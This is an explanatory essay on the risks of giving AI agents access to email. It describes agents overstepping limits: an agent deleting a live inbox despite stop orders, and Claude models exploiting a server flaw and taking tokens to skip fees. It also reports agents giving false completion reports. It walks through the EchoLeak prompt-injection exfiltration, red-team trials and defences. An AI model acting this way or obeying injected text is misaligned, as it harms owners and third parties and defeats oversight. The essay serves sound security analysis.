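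The 90% figure is also a poor guide to how much he would gain. If AI instantly does a share *p* of his work, he can work 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast, which is ten times as fast at 90%. But he allowed that the true share might be 60% or 99%, which would make him 2.5 or 100 times as fast. Instructing the AI and checking its results would reduce the gain sharply. If AI does 90% of the work but this supervision takes a quarter of the time that work used to take, he still needs 10% of his old hours for what AI cannot do and another 22.5% for supervision, so he is about three times as fast.

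### The argument from competition

Many at the IAS meeting thought scientists needed AI to stay competitive. The argument is that AI makes researchers more productive and the profession rewards productivity, so anyone who abstains will fall behind. People who dislike the technology can still find this persuasive, since they may lose out whether or not they think the change is good for science.

There is reasonable evidence for the first two steps. Even the modest surveys find a gain, and it is probably larger for theorists. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, found an advantage for individual scientists who used AI before agents like Claude Code existed, along with a narrowing of what science as a whole studies. The astrophysicist David Hogg, a critic of wholesale adoption, observes in *Why do we do astrophysics?*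 (2026) that researchers with more publications and citations tend to do better in the job market, especially early in their careers. He expects strong pressure to use tools that speed up publishing.

That pressure is much weaker for the professor, who has a senior post and would keep it even if he published more slowly. The argument applies best to the younger people in the room.

The evidence does not support going beyond using AI to giving it full access. A competitor who gives an agent only a project folder gets the same benefit Schwartz did. A researcher who doesn't let an agent into his email would fall behind only if he lost a good deal of time handling it himself, and nobody seems to have measured that loss.

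### What research is for

Hogg mainly objects that the argument from competition treats papers as the purpose of research. He believes astrophysics exists for the people who do it and learn from it, and he dislikes hearing that a model does something "better than a graduate student", because students are there to learn. Astrophysics also has almost no practical use. Nothing practical depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old, so a faster answer wouldn't help anyone the way a faster medical result might help a patient.

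He goes further and claims that finding the answers is not really why astrophysicists do their work. He argues that anyone able to earn a PhD in the subject could make more money elsewhere and pay several astrophysicists to find the answers sooner. This is clever but not quite convincing, because people can want to know something and also want to discover it themselves, and few physicists could count on becoming rich enough to hire a team. His weaker claim, that doing the work is a large part of its value, is enough to support his case.

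Hogg considers two extreme policies and rejects both. He estimates that if astrophysicists let language models produce papers freely, machines could eventually write them 100 million to a billion times as fast as one person. Human researchers could not read or check that literature, and would eventually stop being astrophysicists. Banning the models would require constant policing and restrict academic freedom. He uses them himself, and repeats a colleague's suggestion that researchers treat a model like a colleague who is not a co-author. A researcher might ask such a colleague to find a reference or help speed up some code, but not to write the paper, and few people would give that colleague their email password.

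The cosmologist Roberto Trotta is more worried about lost skill. *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (Trotta, 2026) begins with a colleague who boasted of doing in a day what used to take three months. Trotta argues that academia's main aim is to advance knowledge for humans, and that researchers who hand over their thinking to AI will gradually become unable to supervise it. He fears that universities will replace PhD places with cheaper AI subscriptions, and that scientists will feel trapped in an "AI arms race".

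His evidence for the loss of skill comes from experiments on essay writing and creative thinking, and he says only that it "seems plausible" that the effects carry over to science. In February he thought that agents could not yet manage the long chains of reasoning that entirely new problems require, but the results of Chandra and colleagues already make that view much harder to maintain. Better models do not resolve his worry about people losing skill, since they give researchers more reason to stop practising.

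Schwartz says he learns a great deal every day and never gets stuck any more, which does not suggest that his mind is in decline. But he also says that the routine work he now gives Claude is one of the main ways graduate students learn, and he could recognise the faulty formula only because he already knew the subject well. Hogg and Trotta have a stronger case about students than about established professors. Their argument also matters for the IAS's visiting members, many of whom will go on to train students elsewhere.

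## An attack that arrives by email: EchoLeak

In 2025, security researchers showed that a stranger could steal someone's private data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending a single email. Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside Microsoft's office programs and uses its owner's mail and files to answer questions. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw, named it EchoLeak and told Microsoft about it in January. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

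EchoLeak was rated critical, scoring 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale for software flaws. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that customers did not have to do anything to get the fix, and that there is no evidence that anyone used the flaw maliciously. The lack of evidence is reassuring but not conclusive, because a victim would have seen very little sign of an attack.

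### How the data got out

When the owner asks Copilot a question, a search program looks through the mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the text the model reads. EchoLeak took advantage of this search. In general terms, the attack went as follows:

1. A stranger sends an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for the assistant. Nothing happens yet.
2. Some time later, the owner asks Copilot about something else. The search picks up the stranger's email along with private material.
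3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It adds an image from the internet to its answer and writes some of the private material into the image's web address.
4. The owner's browser loads the image automatically, as it does on any web page. The request for the image delivers the private material to the attacker.

Aim Labs called this a "zero-click" attack because the owner never clicks on anything, and described it as the first of its kind against an AI system. Copilot did not need permission to send email, because the browser sent the data.

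Microsoft had safeguards against each part of this attack. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study by Reddy and Gujral of George Washington University, traces how the attack got past each one in turn. It evaded a filter that looked for hostile instructions, a rule that removed outside links from answers, and a browser restriction on where images could come from. If the browser restriction had worked, the owner would have had to click a link before any data left.

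### Why other assistants share the weakness

Microsoft could close this particular route, but all language models share the underlying weakness. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains that models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but that they will do so wherever the instructions come from. An email reaches the model in the same stream of text as the owner's request, so the model cannot reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from the sender's.

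Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, and Meta calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". Developers can train a model to give its owner's words more weight, but this only makes mistakes less likely.

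A model cannot solve the problem by ignoring every instruction in an email, because ordinary mail is full of requests that a useful agent has to act on, such as a referee asking for larger error bars or a co-author asking for the latest data. The attacker's text therefore only has to look like part of the job. Sometimes a stranger can persuade an agent openly, without hidden text.

EchoLeak was unusual mainly because the victim didn't have to click anything. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called it an extended version of an attack that researchers had already demonstrated in a dozen products. The products he lists include ChatGPT, Slack, Grok and the Claude app. The companies fixed almost all of these flaws quickly, usually by blocking the route attackers used to get data out, but the models remained vulnerable to hostile instructions.

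### The lethal trifecta in a mailbox

An attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta." Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

An agent with full access to a mailbox has all three. The stored messages are private data, incoming mail is untrusted content, and permission to send mail lets the agent pass data to outsiders. Willison gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to forward password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. The attacker can use those messages to take over other accounts.

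Forbidding the agent to send mail helps a great deal, but EchoLeak shows that data can also leave in other ways. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection from his blog, describes a similar problem in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in May 2026. That agent could send messages to its owner's inbox without asking. A message never left the mailbox, but when the owner opened it, it could load outside images and pass an attacker the links to private files.

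An agent that reads mail and saves its replies as drafts is therefore much safer than one that sends them, provided that the owner blocks outside images and the agent cannot open arbitrary web addresses or run commands. A command can upload data without using the mail program.

### How well current models resist

Models became much better at resisting these attacks during 2026, but the measured rates depend heavily on who is attacking and how many attempts they get. The following are the main results from two early September system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models.

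| Type of attack | Model and protection | Attempts per scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | Claude Fable 5.1, without special filters | 1 | 0.1% chance of success |
| Known attacks | Claude Fable 5.1, without special filters | 15 | 1.0% chance of at least one success |
| Known attacks | GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards | 15 | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
| Attacks on a browser agent | Claude Fable 5.1 in Cowork, in auto mode | 10 | Succeeded in 0 of 110 scenarios |
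| Adaptive attacks on screen control | Claude Fable 5.1, with filters | 200 | Succeeded in 2 of 14 scenarios |
| Adaptive attacks on a coding agent | Claude Fable 5.1, with filters | 200 | Succeeded in 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Stronger adaptive attacks on a coding agent | Claude Fable 5.1, with filters | 200 | Succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios |

The known attacks come from the security company Gray Swan, which runs public competitions to trick AI agents and keeps the attacks that work on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports attack success rates between 24% and 53% for most other companies' models when the attacker has 15 attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used slightly different sets of about 1,800 attacks and different safeguards, so the gap between Astra and Fable is approximate.

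Access to mail through a connector is closest to what Gray Swan calls tool use, where none of the attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts. The success rate for screen control was 4.1%. This suggests a professor who wants an agent to handle his mail should prefer a connector to letting it operate his mail program on screen.

OpenAI also tests its models with an automated attacker, GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which arrive in emails, web pages or files, compared with 96.23% for Sol. The failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. However, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company built the attacker to find weaknesses it could fix before release, and that it used the same approach to train Astra. A model may do worse against attack methods it has not trained against. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains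 and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages measure attempts in a test, not the probability of a real breach.

Anthropic also says that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Its card therefore includes adaptive tests, in which Gray Swan's attack program improves with practice. The program trained on the 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then had 200 attempts at each scenario against the new one. A version with more training succeeded in 12.8% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, even with the filters on.

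Anthropic reasonably considers this a stress test, since real attackers do not know the details of their target and risk detection if they keep trying. Nearly all the successful attacks worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers requests that a separate safeguard against hacking flags as suspicious. In the stronger test, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The new model seems very resistant, but its users depend on the whole system, including the older model.

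Outside tests have had mixed results. All 720 attack attempts against Claude Code's auto mode failed in a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger carried out a targeted attack later that month that succeeded about 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which tests models on office work such as analysing a bond portfolio, includes successful attacks on leading models from every provider, even Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, a security company, has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, and the model companies have an interest in reporting few.

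### From one attempt to two hundred

Repeated attempts can make an attack likely to succeed even when each attempt rarely works. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 0.5% per attempt, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% after about 139 attempts.

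Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's adaptive tests on coding agents show how much difference this makes. The third column below is how many of the 40 scenarios the formula predicts will have at least one success.

| Model and attacker | Success per attempt | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, earlier attacker | 0.39% | 22 | 11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, earlier attacker | 2.05% | 39 | 18 |
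| Claude Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | 12.80% | 40 | 36 |

The successes were concentrated in certain scenarios, while in others all 200 attempts failed. The model is the same each time, so an attack that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. Suppose half of all setups are immune and the other half let through 1% of attempts. The average is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of 200 attempts breaks into a randomly chosen setup is 43%, compared with 63% if every setup let through 0.5%.

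Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card came out in February 2026, shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that when the model controlled a screen without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the chance of at least one success would have passed 99% by the 25th. By September, only 0.07% of individual attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in a similar test, a very large improvement even if the tests were not identical.

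This kind of dependence helps an owner whose setup is resistant. However, an attacker who learns from failures can make later attempts more likely to succeed. The attacker can also send one email to many people, as Anthropic points out. At a 0.5% success rate, an email to 1,000 inboxes would compromise five on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. But the same model may handle many of those inboxes, so the same email could fail in all of them one week and succeed in hundreds the next.

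### Defences that do not depend on the model's judgement

Training and filters make a successful attack less likely. Another approach is to design the agent so that an attack can do little harm even if it fools a model.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the owner's instructions from everything the agent reads. One model receives only the owner's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads emails and other untrusted material, but has no tools and cannot change the plan. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against a set of rules.

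Suppose the professor asks his agent to send a draft paper to a co-author whose address is in an old email. The plan is to find the email, extract the address and send the draft. A hostile message cannot add a step that forwards the rest of his mail, because the plan is written before any model reads the message. It could still trick the second model into extracting the attacker's address. But the software records that the address came from an untrusted email, and can refuse to send the draft there unless the rules allow it.

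*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with hostile instructions planted in the data, and that the agent did about as well on the tasks as before. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on multi-agent systems, describes the drop in completed tasks as "comparatively modest" and predicts that the drop will shrink as models get better at planning. It also explains that if one agent passes hostile text to another, CaMeL still treats the text as untrusted data, so the text cannot change the second agent's plan.

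An average loss may understate what a professor would lose. CaMeL suits requests whose steps the agent can work out in advance. It is less suited to a request such as "do whatever the referee asks", because the right steps depend on what an untrusted email contains. People want an agent in their mailbox partly to handle such requests.

CaMeL also works only if developers build it into a product. Willison noted in 2025 that such designs do not help people who combine tools themselves, as the professor probably did. He advised such people to avoid the trifecta altogether.

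Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns similar advice into a rule that is easier to apply. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of three properties in any one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world

If a task needs all three, the agent needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. The third property is broader than Willison's because it covers damage as well as theft. An agent that could delete a simulation on a server but not send anything out would still have this property.

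Meta applies the rule to an imaginary email assistant in three ways. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders, it could work without access to private data, or it could send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The first option would work badly for a professor, since editors, applicants and unfamiliar colleagues have good reasons to write to him. A trusted colleague can also forward a hostile message without noticing. The second would defeat the purpose of giving the agent his mailbox. Checking drafts is the practical choice, though he has to spend time reading each one.

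Meta gives worked examples but does not measure how many tasks the rule prevents an agent from completing. It acknowledges that the rule fails if users confirm warnings blindly and does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. Approval prompts and sandboxes are two common ways to put the rule into practice, and both have weaknesses.

A related restriction in ChatGPT, OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, became available in June 2026. It limits the network requests through which stolen data could leave. It does not stop hostile instructions from reaching the model, so they can still make an answer wrong. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" and was for people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they handle. Willison welcomed it, but took its existence to mean that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against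 a determined attacker.

Fixed rules can also have gaps. Claude's tool for opening web pages was supposed to visit only addresses that came from the user or from a search. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had found an exception to this rule and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the exception. A gap like this is easier to repair than a model's judgement, because a developer can find and change the faulty rule.

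### Whether the risk is now small enough to accept

The professor could reasonably argue that he no longer needs to worry. Nobody is known to have lost data through EchoLeak, and as late as September 2025 Willison noted that no one had yet stolen millions of dollars this way. The best models now resist almost all known attacks. A stranger who writes to the professor doesn't know which agent he uses, can't practise on his setup and has little reason to make 200 attempts on an astrophysicist. Email is risky even without an agent, since a person who types his password into a fake login page can give an attacker the same mailbox.

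Much of this is right. Someone with a current model, automatic checks and little of value in their mailbox could sensibly accept the risk. Willison's standard, that "99% is a failing grade" in security, is too strict for a private decision like this, because people often accept small risks when the benefit is large enough.

It is harder to say that the professor's risk is small, because nobody has measured how often he receives serious attacks or how often they succeed. Suppose he receives one a week and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. If the attempts are independent, his chance of at least one breach in a year is about 5%, which is high for the loss of a whole mailbox. With a success rate of 0.01%, the chance is about 0.5%, which many people would accept. The published tests don't show which figure is closer to the truth, because they don't follow a working mailbox over months. Attackers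 don't need an interest in astrophysics to reach him, because they can send the same email to every address at a university.

The professor also made his argument in January 2026, when there was much less evidence for it. That month, Willison reported that within days of Claude Cowork's release, researchers had found a way to make it send a user's files to an attacker. The 17.8% success rate against Claude Opus 4.6 dates from the following month. Later improvements may make a similar arrangement reasonable today, but he could not have relied on them.

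The professor could also cut the risk by having the agent only draft replies, which he would check and send himself. This would close the most direct route by which a stranger's email could extract the contents of his mailbox. If he sends 30 replies a day and each takes 20 seconds to check, he would spend ten minutes a day on this, which is little compared with the advantage he described to his colleagues.

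## A trial of agents with their own email, files and command line

A stranger can sometimes get an agent to do something just by asking, without using hidden instructions. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty AI researchers tried this and much else on six agents that had email, files and a command line. The trial began on 2 February 2026, the day after the date of Kipping's episode, and is the published experiment closest to the professor's arrangement.

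### How the trial worked

The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to email and chat, lets it run commands, and stores notes for it between conversations. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a virtual machine (a simulated computer on a hosting company's servers) and a Proton Mail email account. The agents could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite the files that held their own instructions.

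Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. Everyone else counted as a non-owner but could also write to the agents, by email or on the chat service Discord. Jarvis's owner was a fictional graphic designer called Danny, whose mailbox the researchers filled with invented personal details.

The agents' first task was to find members of the lab and send them a greeting. After that, the testers had no script. Shapira and colleagues encouraged them to look for weaknesses and try to "break" the agents. The testers tried impersonation, emotional pressure, hidden instructions and requests that would use up storage.

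The agents were less independent than this suggests. OpenClaw can wake an agent every half hour to check its mail, but scheduled tasks often failed in the first week, and people started most of the actions. However, nobody had to approve individual actions, as Shapira (2026) notes in a web summary of the same title. Even an instruction to check email and reply when appropriate took several days to get right, because the agent kept answering messages it had already answered, according to a revised version of the paper by Shapira and colleagues.

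### Private mail for people who asked

One tester complained to Ash that his emails had gone missing. He said he was running out of time and asked for a list of all recent messages so that he could pick out his own. Ash sent him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, Ash also sent him the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

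Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number in one of Danny's emails. But when a tester asked for the emails themselves, Jarvis supplied the text, including that number and a bank account number. It had reacted to the wording of the request without checking what the email contained. This is a serious weakness in an agent that handles a professor's mailbox, where most of the sensitive material is in ordinary threads that nobody has marked as secret.

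The Claude agents, Doug and Mira, made similar mistakes with files, carrying out most of the file commands that a non-owner requested, including ones that did nothing for their owner. When a tester asked Doug to arrange a meeting with the owner, Doug became suspicious and refused, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

Shapira and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom an agent serves, who else is involved and what it owes each of them. OpenClaw's instructions name the owner, but the model cannot verify who is writing to it. The agents tended to satisfy whoever wrote most urgently or most recently.

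This explanation is plausible, but agents with email don't have to behave this way. The software around the model could block the release of mail to anyone except the owner, whatever the model outputs. Shapira and colleagues accept that better engineering would fix some of the failures, but they think others will persist as long as models process instructions and data in the same stream.

### A disproportionate deletion

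Another tester emailed Ash a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. Ash agreed, then revealed on Discord that there was a secret, though not what it was. The tester asked Ash to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so it looked for alternatives and eventually offered to reset its whole email set-up. She agreed, and confirmed when Ash asked her to.

Ash then wiped the mail program on its machine and lost access to its email until the owner reinstalled the program by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on Proton's website.

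Ash had asked for confirmation before doing this, but it had asked the tester rather than its owner. An approval prompt protects the owner only if the owner answers it. In Claude Code, the prompt appears in the user's own session, so someone who messages the user cannot answer it. An agent that confirms requests by email or chat with whoever made them lacks this protection.

### False reports of completion

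The owner could easily check the claim about the deleted email by opening the mailbox. Some of Ash's other reports were closer to the truth and harder to recognize as false. Ash had published a post naming six researchers without their consent, and when one of them objected, Ash said it had deleted the names from its memory. It had removed them from its stored notes, but they were still in the text of the current conversation, as another researcher noticed. Ash also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but then replied to the next person who wrote.

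Another time, a tester asked Ash to monitor a file. Ash started two background programs and reported "Setup Complete!" This was true, but the report didn't mention that the programs would run until somebody stopped them, which the owner would have wanted to know.

Owners rely on such reports to decide what to look at. If an agent tells the professor that it has answered a referee and filed the thread, he has no reason to open the thread, and a mistake there could go unnoticed for weeks. Asking the same agent whether it did the work adds little, as Schwartz found with Claude. The sent-mail folder and the mail server's records are better evidence, because the model does not write them. Shapira and colleagues say that agents "frequently" reported success they hadn't achieved, but they did not count these reports, so the error rate is unknown.

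### Impersonating the owner

A tester also posed as Ash's owner. In a Discord channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account was not the owner's and refused. But in a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier exchange and accepted the false identity. When told to, it then overwrote the files that held its memory and instructions, and gave the impostor administrative control.

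After the two weeks ended, a tester posing as the owner told Ash about an invented emergency and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash sent its full mailing list a message accusing a named person, and within minutes lab members were asking about it. Most of the other failures harmed the owner, but this one would also harm the person accused and mislead everyone who received the message. Such a message would be worse coming from a professor's real address, because editors and colleagues would have good reason to believe it.

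### Cases in which the agents behaved well

Shapira's web summary lists ten cases of vulnerability and six of good behaviour, often from the same agents. Ash rejected more than 14 attempts to control it with encoded text, fake system messages and instructions inside an image. It also refused to send an email with a forged sender, even after the tester called the request a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had handed over Danny's emails, refused to change a bank account number in them.

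Doug and Mira both rejected an email from a tester who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over his accounts. They were right to reject it, but their check was poor because they asked for confirmation through the Discord account that the impostor had supposedly taken over. In another case, a researcher made the same suspicious request to both agents, and Mira complied. Doug noticed the repeated request and warned Mira, which then said it would stop and asked the owner for guidance.

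The agents did best with requests that looked like attacks and worst with those that looked like office work. This is a problem for an agent that handles email, because most email is office work and a competent fraudster will imitate it.

### How strong the evidence is

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, which requires only one example. They did not try to measure how often the failures happen. The testers were looking for failures and did not record every unsuccessful attempt to cause one. For instance, several researchers tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate the probability of failure from the ten cases.

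The trial is also a poor guide to which model is safer. Agents running Kimi appear in nine of the ten vulnerability cases, while Doug and Mira, which ran Claude, the model the professor used, appear in only two. But Ash, a Kimi agent, appears in eight of the sixteen cases because the testers used it most. Doug and Mira might have failed more often if the testers had used them as much.

Several testers are also authors of the paper, but they published the chat logs, and checking the cases against the logs led to corrections. According to the original paper, two agents kept each other talking for at least nine days. In the revised version, the exchange lasted about an hour and the agents ended it themselves. The original also reported that Ash obeyed hostile instructions in a shared document. According to the revision, Ash refused about half the time, and the tester then reworded the instructions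 until it complied in every case.

The revision also concedes that the set-up went against OpenClaw's security advice that the software is not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to an agent's channels. This is a fair objection to the Discord cases but a weaker one to the email cases, since strangers can send email to an agent anyway.

### Tests on later models

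Nobody appears to have repeated the trial on the models of late 2026. The closest later work is *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), in which Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline. They ran five newer models on the rebuilt incidents and on matching versions without the suspected cause. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the suspected cause and in at most 1% without it. The researchers used ordinary software to determine whether harm had occurred, because agents misreport their own actions.

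Most of these incidents differ from the trial, but three groups bear on it.

| Type of incident | Rebuilds | Harm, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent follows text from an untrusted source | 43 | 0% to 28% |
| The agent states false facts that someone relies on | 4 | 0% for three models, about 20% for two |
| Someone persuades the agent in conversation | 2 | 0% for all five |

The bottom row is closest to what the testers did to Ash and Jarvis, and the result is encouraging. But it comes from only about 30 runs, and Wang and colleagues calculate that zero failures in 30 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11%.

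There are other signs of progress. In 51 of the 108 rebuilds, the five models never made the reported mistake, but older or weaker models made it in 23 of those 51 with the test unchanged. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, caused harm in 12% of runs on 63 rebuilds, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same set. Wang and colleagues did not test the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, so these rates may overstate the risk for someone who uses the best model available.

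None of the five models caused harm in the rebuilds that included a confirmation step. The simulated user approved only actions that the task called for, and so was more careful than most real owners. Even so, a confirmation request would have stopped Ash from resetting its email if the request had gone to the owner.

### Comparison with the professor

| | The trial | The professor |
|---|---|---|
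| Mail account | A new account for each agent | Apparently his own |
| Computer | A separate virtual machine | Unknown, but the agents could reach his files and servers |
| Who could write to the agents | Testers, by email and chat | Anyone who knew his address, by email |
| Supervision | No approval of individual actions, though people started most of them | Unknown, but he had stopped checking each edit |
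| Backups | Proton kept the mail, and the owner reinstalled the mail program | Unknown |

The professor had more to lose, because his mailbox would contain years of correspondence, while Ash's was a few days old and held mostly messages from the lab. He could easily have copied one feature of the trial by giving the agent its own address and forwarding only the messages it needed. A stranger who fooled the agent could then have obtained only those messages, and a false announcement would not have come from the professor's account.

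The professor's correspondents were much less hostile than the testers, who had permission to attack and could argue with an agent for an hour. Strangers could argue with his agents only if the agents answered mail unprompted. If the agents worked only when he gave them a task and left their replies as drafts, most of the persuasion used in the trial would have been impossible, and the main danger from strangers would have been hidden instructions in the mail.

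The trial is less reassuring about deletion. The emails survived because Ash reset only the program on its own machine. An agent that can delete messages in the live account can also remove the server's copy.

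## Damage without an attacker: a deleted inbox and actions on real websites

Three weeks after that trial began, an agent did remove mail from a live account, though nobody had tried to trick it. The account belonged to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who works on making AI systems do what people intend. She had been using an OpenClaw agent to help with her email.

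### The deleted inbox

According to TechBriefly (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Yue then connected it to her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

The agent started removing messages anyway. Screenshots that Yue posted, described by Willison (2026), show it running mail commands and labelling them with short notes. In one note it announced a "nuclear option", which was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its list of messages to keep. Yue, who was following on her phone, asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. By 6:03 she had told it to stop three times, the last time in capitals, but it carried on. She ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent, "like I was defusing a bomb", and HackerNoon reports that she killed all the processes there.

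TechBriefly reported more than 200 deleted emails, and other reports say hundreds. Yue called the inbox huge, so this may have been a small part of it. The messages were probably recoverable, because the commands in the screenshots moved them to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps mail for 30 days. Yue does not appear to have said how much she restored.

All of this comes from Yue. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, adds no independent evidence. But her screenshots show the commands and the times, and the story is embarrassing for someone in her job, so there is little reason to doubt it.

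### How an agent loses an instruction

Yue blamed *compaction*, the process by which an agent's software condenses a conversation that has grown too long. It works roughly like this:

1. The model remembers nothing between steps. At each step, the software sends it the conversation so far, including the user's instructions, the agent's commands and their results.
2. Every email the agent reads makes this text longer. The model can take in only a limited amount, called its context window.
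3. When the text approaches the limit, the software has a model write a summary and replaces the older part of the conversation with it.
4. The summary should keep whatever the agent needs to continue. If it records the task but leaves out a condition, the model no longer has any trace of the condition.
5. The model reads the summary and carries on with the task.

In Yue's case, the summary seems to have kept the goal of clearing the inbox but lost the instruction to wait. The agent's mention of its keep list fits this, as it suggests that the results of the earlier sorting had survived.

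A small test inbox cannot reveal this problem. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and each email takes 500. Fifty test emails would fill an eighth of the window, so compaction would never happen. Reading 5,000 emails would take 2.5 million tokens, and the software would have to compact the text at least 12 times. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping the instruction, the chance of it surviving all 12 would be only about 54%.

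Compaction explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it kept going when Yue told it to stop, because those messages arrived after compaction. The software may have held them until the current job finished, so the model had not yet received them, or the model may have received them and kept deleting. A better model would help only in the second case, but the published screenshots don't show which happened.

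Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* notes that the agent later admitted breaking the instruction and apologized. The apology doesn't make a repeat less likely unless the rule is stored where compaction can't remove it, such as in a file that the software sends to the model in full every time. An approval prompt would also survive compaction, because the software produces it.

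Yue could have avoided the problem by letting the agent only read her mail, which was all it needed to make the suggestions she had asked for. She could probably also have stopped it from her phone by withdrawing its access in her Google account settings, although few people would think of that while watching their mail disappear. Running to the computer worked because she was near it. A professor may not be able to do that if the agent works overnight or on a server in another building.

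### Claude on real websites

Yue's agent had apparently lost the rule it broke. In most of the cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026, Claude ran into a restriction and found a way around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and getting around limits on Claude's own tool for opening web pages. (An access token is a piece of text that works like a password between programs.)

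Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives details of several cases.

| Model | What stood in the way | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | It could not reach a university's online tool that it needed for a scientific analysis | Found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands on it |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The server behind a local government's property map required a token | Found working tokens in the map's settings and queried the server directly |
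| Claude Mythos 5 | A state agency charged for access to its database | Took a token from the agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying |

The last case came up while Claude was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, and a professor might ask for similar help. The professor would receive the data he wanted, but he might not learn that he owed somebody a fee unless he checked how the agent had obtained it.

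None of these tasks called for hacking. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, says the cases described in detail arose during web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

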